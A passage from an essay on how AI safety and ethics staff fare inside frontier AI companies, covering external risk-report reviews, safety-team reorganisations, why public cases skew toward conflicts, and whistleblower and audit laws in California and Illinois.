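Disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold can matter more than disagreement about the level of risk. Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards once its models can do a certain amount of research on their own. A reviewer who shows that they already can hasn't questioned the plan, but the company now has to follow a part of it sooner than expected. If the company never made such a promise, it can acknowledge her work and carry on as before.

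The August report also deals with strategy more directly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on it, discusses its section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models. Those benefits are part of the case for the company being in this business at all. METR's October and November reviews covered other sections. A team that had to check this section as thoroughly as the stress-testing team checked the 2025 report would be testing the strategy.

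Doubts about strategy have so far been easier to find elsewhere. When Hubinger publicly supported a colleague who had resigned, he said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He may well have said the same thing inside the company many times.

The reviewers in 2025 and METR in the autumn of 2026 all accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. That may be because the risk was low, but it means these reviews can't show what Anthropic would do if its own team said the risk was too high. Reviewers can at least get smaller changes. After reviewing part of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

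### What happened to ethics staff

Technology companies were hiring people to raise awkward questions before most of those companies had heard of AI alignment. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied people in Silicon Valley they called "ethics owners", whose companies had made them responsible for ethics across several departments. They had to turn public criticism into something their companies could act on. Their colleagues trusted talented engineers to make good decisions, looked for technical solutions to social problems, and assumed that a company could do only as much as the market allowed.

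All of this favours content innovation. An ethics owner who designs a checklist for engineers offers a solution that is cheap and looks technical. If she says the company should stop selling a profitable product, she asks her colleagues to doubt the engineers who built it and to ignore the market.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found something similar among workers whose job was to build ethics into AI products. Their companies had ethics policies, but what people did often had little to do with them. The workers struggled to get attention in companies that prioritised product launches, and they found it hard to express ethical problems in the metrics that companies rewarded. Reorganisations kept breaking up the working relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised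 backgrounds.

Reorganisation is a particular problem for role innovators. Suppose an evaluator spends two years persuading a product manager to expect her opinion before each launch. If the company then moves the manager to another department, the evaluator loses most of what she achieved, even though nobody objected to it.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly. It created a mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its aim that AGI should benefit everyone, then disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also shut down its preparedness team, which had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and later admitted in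 a note that it should have asked OpenAI for comment. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

This kind of change might help, because a biologist who works alongside the people building a model can influence it earlier than one who tests it at the end. But a separate team seems more likely to say that the combined risk is too high. When several people each own one risk, they can all do their jobs well without anyone having to consider the total.

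An AI safety researcher may have more bargaining power than an ethics owner at a social media company had, because leaders of AI companies often say they fear what they are building and few people have the skills to make it safer. But she also faces faster competition and more secrecy.

### Why the public cases are mostly conflicts

Journalists hear when a company fires someone or a well-known researcher resigns with a warning, but rarely when a manager reads an evaluator's memo and agrees to let her comment on future releases. Suppose twenty safety staff try to give their jobs a new purpose, and six succeed quietly, ten fail quietly, three give up and find other work, and one resigns in public. A newspaper reader would know of one case and might conclude that everyone who tries has to resign.

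The people involved also have different reasons to talk. An employee who has just won a new mandate needs her colleagues' goodwill, so she probably won't tell a reporter how hard they were to persuade. Someone who has left has less to lose by talking. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter after OpenAI dismissed them, and they wanted to defend their reputations as well as the company's culture.

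Some conflicts also stay hidden, so there could be more than are publicly known. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of those who signed an open letter about AI risks did so anonymously. Accounts of cooperation can also be biased, since most of what outsiders know about the stress-testing team comes from Anthropic, which chose to publish its reviews. The public cases can therefore show what can go wrong and how, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

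### What two state laws might change

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 letter whose signers included current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked companies not to retaliate against staff who made risks public after other ways of raising them had failed. After the firings in 2026, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that they showed the danger of letting the companies do so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he sees a lot of conflicts, but he has a point that an employer's promise is of little use to an employee who has just lost her job.

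California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The law also protects reports that the developer has broken it. Large developers must let staff report anonymously inside the company and pass the reports on to senior officers and directors.

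The burden of proof may matter as much as the list of protected reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, her employer has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That makes it riskier for a company to use a minor policy breach as a pretext.

SB 53 probably doesn't protect a researcher for what she tells an outside evaluator such as METR, even if talking to evaluators is her job, because outside evaluators are not on the law's list. The list also omits journalists and the public, whom the people behind the 2024 letter wanted staff to be able to warn. The law is also easier to use for some doubts than for others. A staff evaluator who finds that managers have hidden a dangerous test result has something specific to report. If she thinks the company is going too fast, she will find it harder to show a specific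 danger, even if she is right.

SB 53 mostly protects people who report that a company is failing to do what it should, and doesn't give anyone a say in the company's plans. It could still help a role innovator indirectly, because directors who regularly read reports from safety staff may come to expect advice from them.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state to do so (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Auditors will need people inside each company to find documents and answer questions, so talking to outsiders will be an official part of somebody's job. That would make a dispute like Korbak's less likely, at least about whether the conversations should happen.

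The audits' effect on strategy will depend on what auditors have to check. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, staff will get better at keeping records, and a company with a weak framework could pass easily. If they also check whether the framework is good enough, an evaluator at the company could tell them what she thinks is missing, and her managers would have to respond once an auditor had put it in writing.

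Until then, a safety hire depends mostly on what her employer has agreed to. Before she speaks to an outside evaluator, she should ask her employer what she may tell them and get the answer in writing.
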